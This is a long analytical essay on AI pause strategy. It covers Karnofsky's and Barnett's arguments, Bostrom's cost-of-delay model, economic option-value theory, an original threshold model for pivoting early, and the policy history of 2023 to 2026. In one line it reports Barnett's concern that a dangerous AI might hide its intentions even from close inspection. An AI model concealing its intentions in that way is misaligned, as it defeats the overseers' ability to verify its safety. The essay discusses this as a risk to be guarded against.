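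His two examples suggest that the design of a pause matters more than its date. He thought an American law against training models beyond a threshold set by the best existing ones would probably be good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could put convincing limits on the risk. He thought so even if enforcement was weak at first, other countries had not joined and chips kept improving, because the law would show the world how serious the danger was. He thought a pause imposed by executive orders would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next party in power was likely to overturn the orders. He had little confidence in either judgement. Hardware and algorithms could keep improving during either pause, so the two differ mainly in public support and duration. An early campaign is therefore dangerous mainly if it wins a rule before there is enough support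 to keep that rule in place.

One commenter pointed to surveys suggesting that the public would back a strictly enforced global pause. Another doubted that people would support Karnofsky's preferred version, because banning better AI chips for more than ten years could effectively dismantle Nvidia, causing large job losses and a fall in the stock market.

Karnofsky's alternative was conditional pausing. A developer would adopt a responsible scaling policy, like Anthropic's, and commit to pause if its models became dangerous before it had protections in place. He expected this to appeal to people who think the danger is remote, people who think safety research will keep up, and people who mainly want the United States to stay ahead. Developers could try out rules and fix their faults, which seemed better to him than relying wholly on regulation that might take years. He still thought regulation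 was necessary and expected that it should be stricter than the companies' policies. He recognised that governments might treat those policies as enough, but thought the risk was fairly low and worth taking.

Conditional promises have proved fragile as well. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 mainly because it worried about stopping alone, a concern very close to Shulman's objection to an early pause. Putting the pause off did not remove this problem, because nothing bound Anthropic's rivals to stop with it.

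### A pause that nobody lifts

Karnofsky feared a pause that would end badly, and in the same year the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that society might start one and never end it. He put the chance of an "indefinite" pause at between 10 and 50 per cent, defining it as legal restrictions that have no fixed end date and delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. He allowed that such restrictions might not last forever, so his figure is not an estimate of how likely a permanent ban is.

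Barnett pointed out that some moratoriums have been temporary and others have lasted. Scientists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 halt to recombinant DNA research, and the American government's 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research was also temporary. But the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to a treaty in 1963, and many countries' bans on human cloning show no sign of ending. Germany's nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident in 2011 was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every reactor. In the United States, building a nuclear plant remains legal, yet nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990, partly because regulators can keep tightening the rules. These cases show that a temporary halt can become permanent, but not how often that happens, because he chose them to illustrate the possibility.

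He gave two reasons why AI might follow the German pattern. If a pause can end only when developers prove their systems safe, it may never end, because a dangerous AI might hide its intentions even from close inspection. The compute overhang also grows as a pause lasts longer, so lifting the pause becomes more frightening each year and governments may keep extending it.

Such a pause would also be very hard to enforce. Barnett started from an estimate that training a human-level AI might eventually take about 10^24 calculations, which would have cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two to three years, so even if an international ban made chips eleven times more expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase in about a decade. Better algorithms would cut the cost further, and they can come from small experiments that anyone can publish. Any country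 that broke the ban could become immensely rich, and governments have failed to close tax havens, which offer much smaller rewards.

Barnett concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need something like a world government with a global police force. He thought such a regime could damage institutions in ways that outlast the pause, much as political attitudes in eastern and western Germany still differ decades after reunification. He agreed that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he thought the evidence in 2023 fell far short of showing one. His optimism rested partly on the behaviour of GPT-4, which seemed to him to understand ordinary morality about as well as an adult.

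Some people would accept the risk of rules that are too strict. Scott Alexander's overview of the debate, *Pause For Thought* on Astral Codex Ten, describes their argument that regulation fails in a predictable way, usually stopping bad things but stopping good things as well. His example is that the United States has had no major nuclear accident since it set up its nuclear regulator in 1975, because the regulator prevented new plants. (This leaves out the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which released little radiation.) On this argument, a pause that drags on deprives people of the benefits of AI but keeps them safe from it.

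Barnett's argument is somewhat inconsistent. As advanced AI becomes cheaper to train, a permanent pause becomes less likely unless governments build the surveillance he fears. Without it, the pause eventually fails, and the danger comes from how it fails. The damage could be fully unrecoverable if governments do build it, because the institutions that would have to decide how to use AI would be corrupt. That is a serious possibility, but it requires a long series of political choices, many of which people could reverse along the way. It is a much stronger argument against a pause with no conditions for ending it than against pausing early.

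### How long is too long?

Nick Bostrom's paper gives a way to estimate when a delay becomes worse than no delay. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. The operation may kill the patient, but the disease will too, so waiting for a better surgeon is sensible only for a limited time.

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure x, launching increases life expectancy if

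(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised the remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the acceptable risk would fall to 33 per cent.

He then allows for waiting. He assumes that one in forty people dies each year before the launch, while safety research reduces the probability that the launch will fail by a fixed proportion each year. The table lists his best waiting times when that proportion is 10 per cent.

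| Assumption | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years count 3% less per year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Same discount, and life after AGI is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |

Waiting times are somewhat longer if people value each extra year of life less than the one before. They are short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, and usually short when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

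The top row follows from a simple rule. Write m₀ for the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ for the rate after it (1/1,400), and k for the speed at which the risk shrinks, which is about 0.105 when it falls by 10 per cent a year. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

or about 19 per cent. At that point another year of research would cut the risk by about two percentage points. But one person in forty would die during the year, and each of them would have had an 81 per cent chance of a very long life, so the year would cost about as much as it gained. A risk that starts at 50 per cent takes 9.4 years to fall that far.

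Most people would find a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone appalling. It is acceptable in the model because everyone now alive would otherwise almost certainly die within a century.

Bostrom prefers a brief pause just before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Shulman and Davidson want something similar. Such a pause makes sense if safety research goes fastest once researchers have a nearly finished system to study. Bostrom adds that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

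Under the same assumptions, suppose the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. Launching at once gives each person an expected 700 years of life. Waiting the ideal 9.4 years gives about 910, and waiting twice as long gives about 830. Launching 9.4 years too soon therefore loses each person 210 expected years, while launching 9.4 years too late loses 80. A pause would have to last about 28 years before it was worse than no pause. So moderate delay is the smaller mistake here, even in a model that counts only people now alive and gives great weight to their deaths. This supports Barnett's fear of a pause that nobody lifts, but not a general fear of pausing.

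The simple version also leaves out the dangers that worry Shulman and Karnofsky. It has one launch date and no rivals, and safety improves steadily for as long as everyone waits. A pause that gave up a lead would reduce the risk less reliably and could increase it.

The main reply to Bostrom is that future people count too. A commenter on Karnofsky's post applied this to his own family, saying he would accept dying without life-extending treatments if his children survived, and that he expected most parents to agree. Bostrom's own earlier work supports the reply. In 2003 he argued that, for a utilitarian, a delay of more than ten million years could be worthwhile if it cut the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point.

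Barnett thinks the 2003 argument relies on doubtful assumptions. It assumes that twice as many galaxies would be twice as good, that people now alive are replaceable, that the distant future matters as much as the present, and that our descendants would build an equally valuable civilisation after a very long delay. Barnett finds the last especially weak, because people who think human values are too fragile to entrust to AI should also worry about what millions of years of cultural and biological change would do to those values.

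An early pause alone is recoverable under either way of counting. The delays to worry about are those that never end or that make the eventual launch more dangerous.

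## A model in which both mistakes can be permanent

Bostrom's calculation assigns a loss to every year of delay, but it leaves out the possibility that an early move could spoil a later one. Economists have worked on related problems since the 1970s, mostly about the environment. In these problems, a government has to choose between acting and waiting, it will know more later, and at least one of its choices is permanent. The right decision depends on which choice is permanent.

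### Keeping the choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, studied choices that destroy something irreplaceable, such as building on wild land. They showed that the prospect of learning more about the land's value is a reason to delay building.

Suppose a government can build a dam worth 100 that would permanently flood a valley. The valley is equally likely to turn out to be worth 180 or nothing, and everyone will know which in a year. Its average value is 90, so a planner who compares the averages builds the dam now. But a dam built a year later would still be worth, say, 95. If the government waits, it can keep the valley if it proves valuable and build the dam if it doesn't, for an average of 137.5. That is 37.5 more than building now, because the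 government can decide after learning what the valley is worth. Economists call this kind of gain option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more.

In that example the permanent mistake is to act. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) applies the same argument to a failure to act. In its example, sewage slowly fills a lake with nutrients. When the sewage stops, the lake does not just reverse its decline, because algae have absorbed the nutrients, which recycle after the algae sink to the bottom. Trout may come back over many years if the sewage stops soon enough, but if it stops too late, another species may have taken their place and they may never return.

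An authority that does not know how close the lake is to that point can build a treatment plant now. If the lake proves to have been in no danger, Fisher and Hanemann write, "we can always resume pollution later". If the authority waits and the trout disappear, no treatment plant will bring them back. The asymmetry premise is correct here on their assumptions, one of which is that the authority can reverse an early decision to act. It may lose what it spent on the plant, but it can still do later whatever it could have done before.

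In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the same idea into a rule for regulators. He contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn" and compares early precautions to financial options. Someone might buy land with gold under it even though the gold costs too much to extract, because owning the land gives them the right to mine if the cost falls. Similarly, a regulator who pays for precautions now can prevent a loss later if it proves to be large. Sunstein notes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, since even an afternoon spent playing tennis is gone for good, so his rule covers only losses that take away people's ability to respond to what they learn.

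### Commitments are permanent too

The cost of a precaution can also be permanent. Pindyck (1998) argues in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility that "work in opposite directions". Environmental damage may last for ever, which favours acting now. But a policy also imposes sunk costs, which nobody can recover. Power companies install equipment to clean their smoke, factories scrap machines that still work, and a law such as the American Clean Air Act commits the country to years of spending. If the pollution turns out to be harmless, that money is still gone, which favours waiting.

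Pindyck, an economist at MIT, calculates how much it favours waiting. In his example, factories emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year. About 2 per cent of the pollutant disappears naturally each year. The government can end all emissions at any time for a one-off cost of $2 billion. Costs and benefits count 4 per cent less for each year they lie in the future.

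By ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government should act at once. The harm prevented is worth about $2.5 billion today, so the policy makes a net gain of about $0.5 billion, and it would break even if the harm were only $16 a ton. But suppose the harm per ton rises and falls unpredictably, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent a year. The right to adopt the policy later is then worth $0.78 billion, more than the gain from adopting it today, so the government should wait until the harm reaches $32 a ton. If the harm falls instead, the government has saved $2 billion, and if it rises, the government can still act and the only loss is the damage from pollution in the meantime.

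His general rule multiplies the ordinary break-even point by γ/(γ − 1). When the harm has no upward or downward trend,

γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2i/σ²)

where i is the discount rate and σ measures how much the harm fluctuates. With i at 0.04 and σ at 0.2, γ is 2 and the break-even point doubles from $16 to $32. With σ at 0.4 the threshold rises to about $60.

Permanent damage brings the threshold back down. If the pollutant never disappeared, the same formula would give a threshold of about $21 instead of $32. That is just above the current $20, so the government would still wait.

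Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes the same tension. A country may want to pollute less today in case the damage is permanent, or to spend less today on pollution control in case the equipment proves useless. Pindyck reports that in an earlier model of Kolstad's, people who expected to learn quickly should pollute less immediately if a policy had no sunk costs. If part of the cost was sunk, he reports, uncertainty could favour either more or less pollution.

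### When each effect wins

Fisher and Hanemann's general test compares how much later information would be worth to someone who had acted now with how much it would be worth to someone who had waited. The prospect of learning strengthens the case for whichever choice makes the information worth more. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, gives a similar condition: the preference for keeping options open holds if information becomes more valuable as people have more freedom to use it.

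An AI safety group therefore needs to ask which choice leaves it better able to use what it learns. The answer may differ between reassigning researchers and using up credibility with lawmakers.

The way the damage builds up also matters. In Pindyck's models, more uncertainty always means more delay because, he explains, adopting a policy commits a country to lower emissions for ever, while waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution. That describes carbon dioxide reasonably well, but it poorly describes any technology that might cause a disaster at a single unknown moment. Pindyck also admits that treating every cost as sunk may be extreme.

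Other models give different answers. Saphores and Carr find no simple rule when uncertainty about the environment is small, but find that a country should cut emissions immediately when it is large enough. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) models a government that does not know whether the harm is trending up or down and learns by watching. The government waits longer when random fluctuations are larger, as in Pindyck's model, but acts sooner on average when the possible trends are steeper. Its best rule is to act once it is confident enough that the trend is upward. AI strategists need a similar rule, because they have to decide how confident they must be that dangerous AI is near before they pivot.

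None of these governments is trying to avoid extinction. For that kind of risk, Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, recommends special precautions against the worst case, for three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions that are expensive now and bring benefits only in the distant future. Regulators may not know enough to assign probabilities to the outcomes. These are good reasons to distrust a decision to wait, but they are less useful if acting early could also make the catastrophe more likely, because the worst case may then follow from either choice.

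### Two routes to the same catastrophe

The model below allows for that possibility. It is an original illustration, not a published result, and the numbers are hypothetical. A group has to decide whether to pivot now or wait, and five quantities matter:

- p is the probability that dangerous AI comes soon. Otherwise it comes later.
- X is the expected loss from failing to act in time. It already allows for the chance that no disaster follows.
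- c is what an early pivot wastes if dangerous AI comes later.
- r is the chance that a late pivot still works.
- q is the chance that an early pivot ruins the later one.

Here r measures how recoverable a late pivot is, and q measures how unrecoverable an early one is. The table gives the expected loss for each combination, compared with pivoting at the right time.

| | AI comes soon (p) | AI comes later (1 − p) |
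|---|---|---|
| Pivot now | 0 | c + qX |
| Wait | (1 − r)X | 0 |

If the group pivots now and dangerous AI comes soon, the pivot is on time. If dangerous AI comes later, the group wastes c and, with probability q, cannot do what it then needs to do. If the group waits and dangerous AI comes soon, it pivots late and fails with probability 1 − r. If it waits and dangerous AI comes later, it can pivot at the right time.

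Pivoting now is better if waiting has the larger expected loss, which is when

p(1 − r)X > (1 − p)(c + qX)

Collecting the terms with p on one side gives the threshold

p* = (c + qX) / ((1 − r)X + c + qX)

The group should pivot now if it thinks the probability that dangerous AI comes soon is above p*, and wait if it thinks the probability is lower.

Let X be 300 and c be 5, so that failing to act in time is sixty times as bad as the waste. In its strongest form, the asymmetry premise sets both q and r to zero, meaning that an early pivot never does lasting harm and a late one never works. The threshold is then 5/305, or 1.6 per cent. The foundation in the earlier example put the chance of dangerous AI arriving within three years at 10 per cent, so it should clearly move its researchers.

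Suppose an early pivot has a one in ten chance of ruining the later one (q = 0.1). The threshold rises to 35/335, or 10.4 per cent, and the same foundation would be close to indifferent. If q is 0.5, the threshold is 34 per cent. If a late pivot also has an even chance of working, the threshold is 51 per cent, so the foundation should pivot now only if it thinks dangerous AI is more likely than not to come soon.

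The waste has little effect on the threshold. With q at 0.1, doubling c from 5 to 10 raises the threshold only from 10.4 to 11.8 per cent, while doubling q to 0.2 with c at 5 raises it to 17.8 per cent. A one-in-sixty chance that an early pivot ruins the later one matters as much as all the waste. The amount of money an early pivot would waste is therefore usually less important than the chance that it ruins the later one.

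The value of r matters less when q is zero. Giving a late pivot an even chance of working then raises the threshold only from 1.6 to 3.2 per cent, so believing that people can often recover from being late is not, by itself, much of a reason to wait. It is a stronger reason when an early pivot is also risky, because with q at 0.1 the same change raises the threshold from 10.4 to 18.9 per cent.

### If practice helps

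Katja Grace and Wei Dai think that a first pause would make a second one easier, which would make q negative in the model. Allowing for this requires one small change, because an early pivot can't improve the odds of a later one that is already certain to work. Suppose instead that the later pivot has some chance of failing whatever the group does now. An early pivot can then lower or raise that chance, q is the increase in it, and the formula for the threshold stays the same.

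If early practice makes the later pivot one percentage point more likely to work, q is −0.01 and the threshold falls to 0.7 per cent. The threshold reaches zero when the improvement is about 1.7 percentage points. Beyond that, pivoting early is worthwhile even if the group is certain that dangerous AI will come later, because the practice reduces the expected loss by more than the early pivot wastes. With q at −0.05, for example, an early pivot wastes 5 but reduces the later expected loss by 15.

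This also shows how to treat uncertainty about whether early action helps or harms. Suppose a first pause has an even chance of making a second one ten points more likely to succeed and an even chance of making it ten points less likely. Then q is zero on average, and the threshold is back at 1.6 per cent. If Grace is right that a first pause is at least as likely to help as to harm, and the two effects are about equal in size, q does not count against pausing early. Someone who wants to save the pause for later has to argue that the harm is more likely than the benefit, or larger, not just that an early pause might backfire.

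### Why a bigger catastrophe does not settle it

People often defend the asymmetry premise by pointing to the size of the loss. The table gives the threshold for increasing values of X, with c fixed at 5.

| | X = 30 | X = 300 | X = 3,000 | X without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0, r = 0 | 14.3% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0% |
| q = 0.1, r = 0 | 21.1% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| q = 0.5, r = 0 | 40% | 34.1% | 33.4% | 33.3% |
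| q = 0.5, r = 0.5 | 57.1% | 50.8% | 50.1% | 50% |

In the top row, each tenfold increase in the loss cuts the threshold by roughly nine-tenths, so a large enough catastrophe justifies pivoting on almost any suspicion. This is the result that Sarma and colleagues warned about. In the other rows the threshold soon stops falling. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by X shows why:

p* = (c/X + q) / (1 − r + c/X + q)

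As X grows, c/X shrinks to nothing, and the threshold approaches

p* → q / (q + 1 − r)

which does not contain X at all. The loss is on both sides of the comparison, so making it larger does not favour either side. What remains is a comparison of two probabilities. Waiting leads to failure with probability p(1 − r), and pivoting now leads to failure with probability (1 − p)q. When the stakes are high enough, the group should choose whichever is smaller.

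Even a very small q has this effect. If an early pivot has one chance in a hundred of ruining the later one, and a late pivot never works, the threshold cannot fall below about 1 per cent, even if the loss is the whole future of humanity. Many people who think about AI timelines would put the chance of dangerous AI arriving soon well above that, but to justify an early pivot they would be relying on a low estimate of q as well as on their forecast. If Yudkowsky is right that humanity gets only one attempt, r is at or near zero. That lowers the threshold, but it still depends on q. Whether q is closer to a hundredth or a half is a factual question about politics, money and rivalry between developers, just as r depends largely on how suddenly AI advances.

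The size of the catastrophe still matters when it is modest. When X is 30, only six times the waste, c is a large part of the threshold, so a group worried about limited harms has good reason to count its spending carefully.

### What the model leaves out

The group in the model must pivot completely or not at all, but real groups can move a fifth of their staff or back one bill out of five. If the risk of spoiling a later attempt grows faster than the size of the pivot, a partial pivot may be best. Pindyck finds something like this when he lets a government cut emissions in steps, with each further cut costing more than the last. In his example, when the future is certain, the government first cuts emissions from 300,000 tons a year to about 70,000, and reaches zero later as the harm grows. With more uncertainty, the first cut is smaller.

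Different measures also have different values of q, and a group can choose among them. The registration rules that Casper and colleagues favour are unlikely to prevent a stricter law later, so they may be worth having if the chance that dangerous AI comes soon is above a couple of per cent. A unilateral pause might be worth it only if that chance is a third or more. A group that uses a single threshold for "pivoting" ignores this difference, and may either delay the low-risk measures or rush the risky ones.

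The model also leaves out learning, except through r. It has two periods and no news between them, whereas a real group would revise p every few months. If clear evidence is likely to arrive before dangerous AI does, waiting is safer than the threshold implies, which amounts to a high r. But the evidence may depend on what people do. Fisher and Hanemann assume that information about the lake arrives whether or not anyone builds the treatment plant. Early AI rules can produce evidence, as incident reporting does, or discourage people from producing it, as Anthropic's old promise to pause may have done.

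The loss may also differ between the two periods. If dangerous AI comes later, governments and researchers may be better prepared, so that a failed pivot does less damage. Halving X in the later period, with q at 0.1, lowers the threshold from 10.4 to 6.3 per cent. If a long delay lets many more developers reach the same abilities, the loss could be larger, which would raise the threshold.

The model assumes a single decision-maker, which is probably its most important simplification. Many groups estimate p separately, and one loud campaign may spoil the later attempt for all of them. Suppose ten groups each have a one in ten chance of overestimating the danger enough to act too early. If their errors are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them does. The Lemoine effect, in which the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm first, works in much the same way.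 A careful group that sets its own threshold correctly may still find that someone else has already used up the public's attention. It then has to decide when a later pivot is already less likely to work, and holding back can't undo that loss.

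## Whether asking early uses up political support

An early campaign can ruin a later one only if it changes how people respond the next time. Tom Davidson's phrase "limited chips" implies that each request uses up part of a fixed stock of goodwill. Katja Grace and Wei Dai think of political support more as an ability that grows with use. On Davidson's view, the people who asked for drastic action in 2023 should have found fewer listeners in 2026, while on Grace and Dai's view they should have found more. Support might also depend mainly on what AI systems do, in which case requests would matter little.

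### The letter of March 2023

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signatories asked every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and in a way outsiders could verify. If the developers would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk.

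No major developer announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, within months. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who wants far stronger action on AI than governments have taken, thought at the time that the letter was a mistake, and he says so again in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

Yet the next eight months brought a lot of official action on AI risk. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction that Shulman supported, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate committee to require licenses for the most powerful models. In July seven companies gave the White House voluntary safety commitments. In October President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and in November the British government held the first international summit on AI safety.

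So the refusal did not end the discussion. A demand that looks extreme can even help a milder one, because a licence or a safety test seems modest beside a six-month halt. But the letter was probably not the main cause of what followed. ChatGPT had reached a very large audience in the months before, and politicians would have noticed it without the letter.

The letter could slowly weaken political support because it named a six-month period. When that period ended, developers had carried on and nothing terrible had happened. The signatories had not predicted a disaster by then, but someone who remembered only the alarm could easily think they had.

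### The OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members. The directors had not first secured the support of the staff or of Microsoft, the company's largest investor. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

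There is little evidence that the board dismissed Altman to slow AI down, though people often describe it that way. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. According to OpenAI's summary of a later review by a law firm, the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors, has complained that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Some of the directors did have ties to AI safety organisations, though, so the failed dismissal probably hurt the reputation of the AI safety movement, which had not asked for it.

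In this case the directors do seem to have used up some of their power. They could legally dismiss the chief executive, but they did so without allies and lost that power. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, resigned, and the company disbanded the team. It is unclear how much the dismissal contributed to this, because a company with a hugely popular product would have felt commercial pressure anyway. The directors' main mistake was to act before they had persuaded the staff, which would have been a mistake in any year.

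### An order that lasted fifteen months

The executive order of October 2023, which Carl Shulman welcomed, required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and to share the results of their safety tests. The 2024 Republican platform called the order a threat to innovation and promised to repeal it. Trump repealed it on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Three weeks later his vice president, J. D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

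The repeal is weaker evidence of backlash than it looks, because Trump cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda that day, on subjects from climate to public health. He might well have cancelled this one even if nobody had ever asked for a pause. The order was also easy to undo, since any president can revoke an executive order with a signature. Karnofsky had warned in 2023 that the next party in power might overturn a pause that rested on such orders.

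Then the Trump administration reversed itself. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this prompted the administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. Fortune (2026) reported that by late July officials had spent two months restricting the most advanced models and releasing them selectively. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

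These measures went much further than a duty to report. The repeal had removed a routine, but the government still had the power to intervene and was still willing to do so when something alarmed officials. Fortune describes officials working with few rules and little transparency, and the public learned about Mythos because Anthropic chose to announce it.

### A veto, then a law

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Mowshowitz still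 holds this lukewarm response against the company, because he thought the bill was already remarkably narrow. Both houses passed it by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models and ignored how risky each use was.

Newsom then appointed a panel of experts, and exactly a year after the veto he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and bars them from punishing whistleblowers. It left out the vetoed bill's compulsory audits and shutdown requirement. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes that the law exempts companies with revenue under $500 million a year. New York passed a comparable law, the RAISE Act, a few months later.

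This sequence fits the idea that political ability grows with practice, since the same senator went back to the same governor with a better-prepared bill and won. But Newsom may have signed the second bill because it asked for much less, and because the federal government had retreated from regulating AI by 2025, which gave states more reason to act. If Wiener had asked for SB 53 first, he might have got it a year earlier, but nothing suggests that the first attempt did more harm than that.

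Colorado has lost more. In 2024 it passed a broad law on AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI and the federal Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An early law can therefore be undone, as an early order can, though not as quickly.

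### A European law older than ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal regulated AI by what people use it for. It banned a few uses and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants, but it had almost nothing on models that can do many different tasks. Legislators added rules for these general-purpose models in 2023, over resistance from France, Germany and Italy, whose governments worried about their own AI companies. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations face the strictest rules.

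If Europe had waited until it understood the problem, it would have started drafting the AI Act in 2023, and the Act took more than three years to pass. The early law was aimed at the wrong target, but it gave legislators something to amend. This somewhat eases the concern, raised in the *International AI Safety Report*, that early measures become entrenched.

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028. It did so because the technical standards that companies needed were late, European governments had become anxious about falling behind economically, and companies had lobbied for relief. All of this could have happened without the public tiring of warnings about catastrophic risks, which the high-risk duties barely address. The rules for general-purpose models, which do address those risks, had applied since August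 2025.

### Who caused the swing

Amodei blames part of the American change of mood on the people who raised the alarm. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, he writes that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. They used language that recalled religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without evidence to justify it. He thinks the backlash was predictable, as was the polarised and deadlocked debate that came with it. By 2025 and 2026, he argues, enthusiasm about AI's opportunities was driving policy, although real danger was considerably closer than in 2023.

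If he is right, overreach did a harm that the asymmetry premise leaves out, because it used up attention in a safer period and left less for a more dangerous one. But he names no vote or decision that overreach changed, and his essay also contains a rival explanation, which is that AI can earn trillions of dollars a year, so even the simplest restraints are hard to pass. Anthropic's record supports that explanation better. By his account, the company argued cautiously for modest measures both when the subject was popular and when it was not, and American policymakers still largely rejected them. If careful requests did as badly as extreme ones, tone cannot have been decisive, unless the extreme requests had already discredited the careful ones.

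Mowshowitz calls this account of the backlash false. He attributes it mainly to a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, and singles out the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He admits that advocates made mistakes, including the 2023 letter and draft laws whose computing thresholds were too low, but says that some people overreach in every important cause and that most advocates were extraordinarily restrained. He argues that restraint also has a downside, because at some point nobody hears careful speakers.

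He also points to the passage of time. People came to treat the fact that nobody had died yet as proof that the warnings were overblown, as they have done with nuclear war. This partly supports the idea that goodwill is limited and can run out, because a warning that comes years before the danger loses force while people wait, however sober its wording.

### The industry's money

Companies and investors spent heavily against regulation, partly to stop states from making AI laws at all. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December Trump issued an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous"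 ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, claimed that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, based on its own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

The 99–1 vote came in the middle of the supposed backlash. Even senators who had little interest in a pause refused to give up their states' power to regulate. This suggests that the swing against AI safety happened mostly in the White House and among technology investors, and hardly at all in Congress.

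The 2026 elections were a larger test of this spending. Leading the Future, a political funding group backed by Andreessen and other technology investors, began with $140 million in commitments and spent at least $54 million in support of light federal regulation. Public First, funded by Amodei and other safety advocates, spent more than $63 million in support of stricter rules. These figures come from a Bloomberg report on NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. According to the report, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided, as did 10 of Public First's 17. The win rates are not comparable because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

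Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Money does not explain much of that result, since Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. The victory also hurt the group. It mobilised safety advocates, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after massive protest from the company's employees, whose threat to resign had brought Altman back in 2023. Of all the groups involved, OpenAI's staff are the clearest example of how a coalition that breaks up can form again, though around a different demand.

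### Support in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories when it appeared (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 two days later. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The word "pacing" is vague. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take it to mean controlling when developers in a given country or worldwide may build AI above a certain capability level. They published a set of draft rules eight days after the letter.

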